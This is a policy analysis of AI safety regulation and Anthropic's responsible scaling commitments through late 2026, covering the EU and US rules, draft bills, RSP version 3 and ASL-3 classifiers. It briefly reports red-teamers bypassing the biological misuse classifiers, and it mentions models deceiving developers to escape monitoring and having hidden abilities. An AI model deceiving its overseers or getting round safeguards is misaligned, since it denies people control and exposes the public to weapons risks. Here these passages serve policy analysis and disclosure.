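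The European Union went further on enforcement. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which Anthropic signed. Signatories must write a safety framework, define levels of unacceptable risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. This gives Europe, at least on paper, a power to block models that California lacks.

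*Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This is good evidence that voluntary practices shape legislation, but it also supports the less flattering interpretation that legislatures pass what the leading companies already find acceptable.

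### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of advanced AI. Sacks also said Anthropic was to blame for a rush of state legislation that was hurting startups.

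Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had consistently preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not produced one. The California law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't cover the startups that Sacks said he was defending. Many startups are Anthropic's customers, and Amodei argued that harming them would make no commercial sense.

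The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals. It doesn't address another kind of regulatory capture, in which a large company influences how strict its own rules are. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 had raised that possibility, because critics thought the company wanted too little regulation rather than too much.

### Why Amodei now wants a power to block

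Amodei returned to binding safety standards in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. His first reason for having waited was that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are difficult to control. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or escape human control, but it could not tell exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Transparency would supply evidence for more precise laws later.

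The other reason was political. Most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and measures such as disclosure and chip export controls "felt like all that was possible". This reason would justify settling for transparency even if stricter rules had been ready.

Amodei's account does not fully match the record. In July 2023 he told Congress that the science of testing was immature, but he still asked for tests that models must pass. In November 2024 he again called for mandatory testing. His narrower proposals of 2025 are easier to explain by what Congress might accept than by a steady belief that only transparency was appropriate.

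According to the essay, he changed his position because of evidence of danger, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he said had upset global cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow soon. He therefore proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified third parties would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. He added that even stricter measures might be necessary if AI later came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

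### From framework to draft bill

Anthropic published its legislative proposal with the essay. The proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and start engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Each developer would also have to certify every year that it was following its safety framework.

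Anthropic was less definite about blocking, writing that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models and listing options that legislators could combine. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To guard against abuse, legislators might require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on specified violations rather than on its own view of the risk.

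President Trump was also pressing Congress to override state AI laws. Anthropic asked Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

Meanwhile, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its proposal, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in *Lawfare*, called the result a licensing system in practice. The government had blocked models without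 the published criteria, independent tests and expedited court review that Anthropic had proposed.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported its high threshold for blocking a model, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its other main provisions. The draft differed considerably from the June framework:

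| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, perhaps with licences and ratings | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people, from a bioweapon, cyberattack or escaped model |
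| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Updating the rules | Annual agency review of which developers are covered, and possibly wider rulemaking | No power for the department to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| State laws | Federal law may override them only if it is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

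Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

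The June framework included requiring the government to go to court as an option, so this provision was not a reversal. The draft's treatment of evaluators and state laws is harder to reconcile with the framework. Anthropic had warned in June that companies might shop for lenient evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors under the draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim attributed the change to Anthropic's fear of an unpredictable government that had already targeted it. That motive is plausible after the events of June, but it does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

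Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it would set standards for evaluators. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

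*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident in almost the same terms as Anthropic's June framework, including the case of a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring outside a test. Both definitions closely follow SB 53. A state law that formalised company practice has thus become a template for a federal one, which is the kind of progression the prototype argument predicts.

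After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Congress had enacted neither text by then. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In the states, the debate had moved to audits. OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill and recommended a requirement like the one in an Illinois bill that includes annual third-party safety audits, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

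## Did the commitments build the norms and knowledge that were promised?

METR and Karnofsky expected companies to adopt similar policies and learn which tests and safeguards worked before governments wrote detailed rules. Many companies have since published policies. What they learned is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

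### How far the practice spread

By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Many had modelled theirs on Anthropic's policy. Anthropic takes some credit for this, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months.

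Governments were also encouraging this kind of commitment. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. This made Anthropic's kind of conditional promise an international norm, though still one without penalties. If Williams and Freund's count is complete, at least four of the sixteen had no framework almost two years later.

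The existence of a framework is weak evidence of its quality. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D in planning for existential risks. Compliance is even harder for outsiders to judge because companies mostly report on themselves.

### What ASL-3 taught Anthropic

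Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer adequately show that its newest model posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous material.

Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy at Anthropic, wrote in the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP required protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply inside the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky was unsure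 whether the result was worth the effort, but he took it as proof that a public target can make a company do safety work it would otherwise neglect.

There is disagreement about how well the classifiers work. In the comments, Oliver Habryka estimated that about ten hours of work would defeat any company's safeguards. His example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement had excluded from these protections. A member of the team that had produced the example acknowledged the error, but added that the team had later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work. The team reported the flaw, which has since been fixed.

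The security results were mixed. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky thought this a reasonable bet but worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from ordinary security. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Anthropic met the standard, but only after making it easier in the same month that it activated the safeguards. The amended policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered, whereas the earlier version had excluded only some of those working for a state.

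Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it believed the safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky found that this influenced later decisions because colleagues who wanted to loosen a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next report.

Anthropic concluded that a company could apply the ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers against biological misuse, at reasonable cost. Some other developers now use similar classifiers. These classifiers are probably the best example of a specific safeguard that companies have tested under a voluntary policy, and that experience is useful to a regulator.

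### Why the thresholds were hard to judge

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would both trigger its own safeguards and produce evidence that could persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, the company found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too far removed from real weapons work to show that the risk was high. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk.

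Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter and called the results ambiguous, but did not name the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that closely matches it. However, the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and six days later Karnofsky described the results of Anthropic's trial as "forthcoming", so they may be different studies.

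Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off.

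Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent) and reached the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

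The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people finished. The results appeared six months after the experiment ended, when companies had already released better models. Anthropic raised the same problem with studies of this kind. A regulator that waited for such a trial before deciding on each model would always decide too late.

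The same difficulty arose with AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic rewrote its RSP on 24 February 2026 and said it had three reasons: ambiguous tests had weakened the public case that AI was dangerous, politics had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements for more dangerous models. On the last point, it cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

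| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to an escape clause | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against state attackers | Implied for later models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Higher ASLs, mostly undefined | Public Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports tied to particular models and standards | Risk Reports on all public models and some internal ones, every three to six months |

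The main change separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund observed that the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

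The industry recommendations remain a kind of draft for regulation. Developers of dangerous models would have to make a strong argument that the models were safe. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each argument was good enough. Karnofsky compared this with how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. He wanted Anthropic to be able to hand the recommendations to governments if political interest suddenly increased.

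The Risk Reports and the Roadmap have produced some results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm of their own accord into eight claims, and lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed a goal due in January 2027, to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic both set this goal and judged that it had been met. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

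In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market flotation that it had met its new policy's threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic treats this threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. It based the decision on its expectations of future models. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold.

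The old policy had a very similar threshold, and Karnofsky believed that crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of such thresholds, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plans after crossing the threshold include ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and external review of its Risk Reports. The announcement supports Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier without the threat of a pause. By the time Anthropic reported this danger, which it had once associated with pausing, its policy no longer required a pause.

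### Karnofsky's reassessment

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had argued for the change since February 2025. He still thought RSPs had pushed companies into safety work, but only when the target was both ambitious and achievable. The ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks were such a target, but security against states was not. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that it had been a mistake to derive a company's goals from the abstract question of what would make risk low.

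RSPs partly succeeded as a testbed for regulation. Karnofsky noted that a requirement to have an "RSP-ish policy" makes up much of the most promising legislation that has passed or come close, including California's SB 53. But he did not think lawmakers had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. The European Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal came after his assessment.

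In his experience, policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so he now expects law to follow what companies already do. If companies adopt more safeguards that don't slow them down, governments can gradually make those safeguards compulsory. This is more modest than his hope in 2023 that if companies agreed on an ambitious set of rules, their agreement would help bring those rules about. It also misses the safeguards that most need regulation, because no company will test a safeguard that is too expensive for it to adopt alone.

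### Was it ever a commitment?

Habryka objected that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises a worried user never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. He acknowledged that the RSP had always allowed for revision, but recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company.

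Habryka cited an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy required at the time and had not ruled out changes to it. This is a fair reading of his words alone, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and that depended on whether the company would keep the policy.

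Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He denied that it could revise the policy at will, saying this revision had taken about a year of effort. He wanted people to ask whether a change was good, without presuming that any loosening was wrong. He had always seen the first RSP as a rough version, and would have argued for a far less ambitious one had he known that people would treat it as fixed. This remark supports Habryka's point, since it suggests that the ambition of the original promise depended on Anthropic being free to withdraw it.

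In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Habryka calling Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and arguing that the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz broadly agreed and thought it more honest to drop the promise early than to break it when it mattered. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied to such criticism that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments offered more transparency that outsiders could verify.

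The argument also concerned strategy. Hubinger, who in 2023 had expected voluntary commitments to lead to "hard regulation", now advised people to give that theory less weight. He wrote that it depended on RSPs becoming regulation, which was "now extremely unlikely to happen", and that version 3 relied on transparency instead. Habryka declared if-then commitments dead and thought advocates should have spent the previous three years asking governments for measures that slow AI immediately, such as legal liability or limits on new data centres. Karnofsky answered that he had seen even less political support for slowing AI down, but that testing for dangerous abilities and matching safeguards to them had changed how companies behaved.

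### Verdicts from outside

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They thought the loss of the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and that no other leading company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and that by its own reasoning it should be campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei called for binding rules three months later.

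A harsher judgement followed on 18 November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

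Amodei defended Anthropic's general strategy later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He conceded that the company had "made many mistakes" but argued that its record justified the approach, and that it had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### New voluntary steps in late 2026

In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six METR staff now had such access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This partly answers the complaint that the company evaluates itself, but no law requires Anthropic to keep granting the access.

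Amodei presents this as a step towards law. Embedded evaluators are one of five principles he proposes for federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. He describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following this framework, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its RSP did not promise this pause, though Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong about the company if it paused for a long time at real cost. It is too early to say whether this pause will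 meet that condition.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned the September plan because it came from the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* describes an agreement among companies, not a draft law, although it has the structure of an if-then commitment. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared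 Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it.
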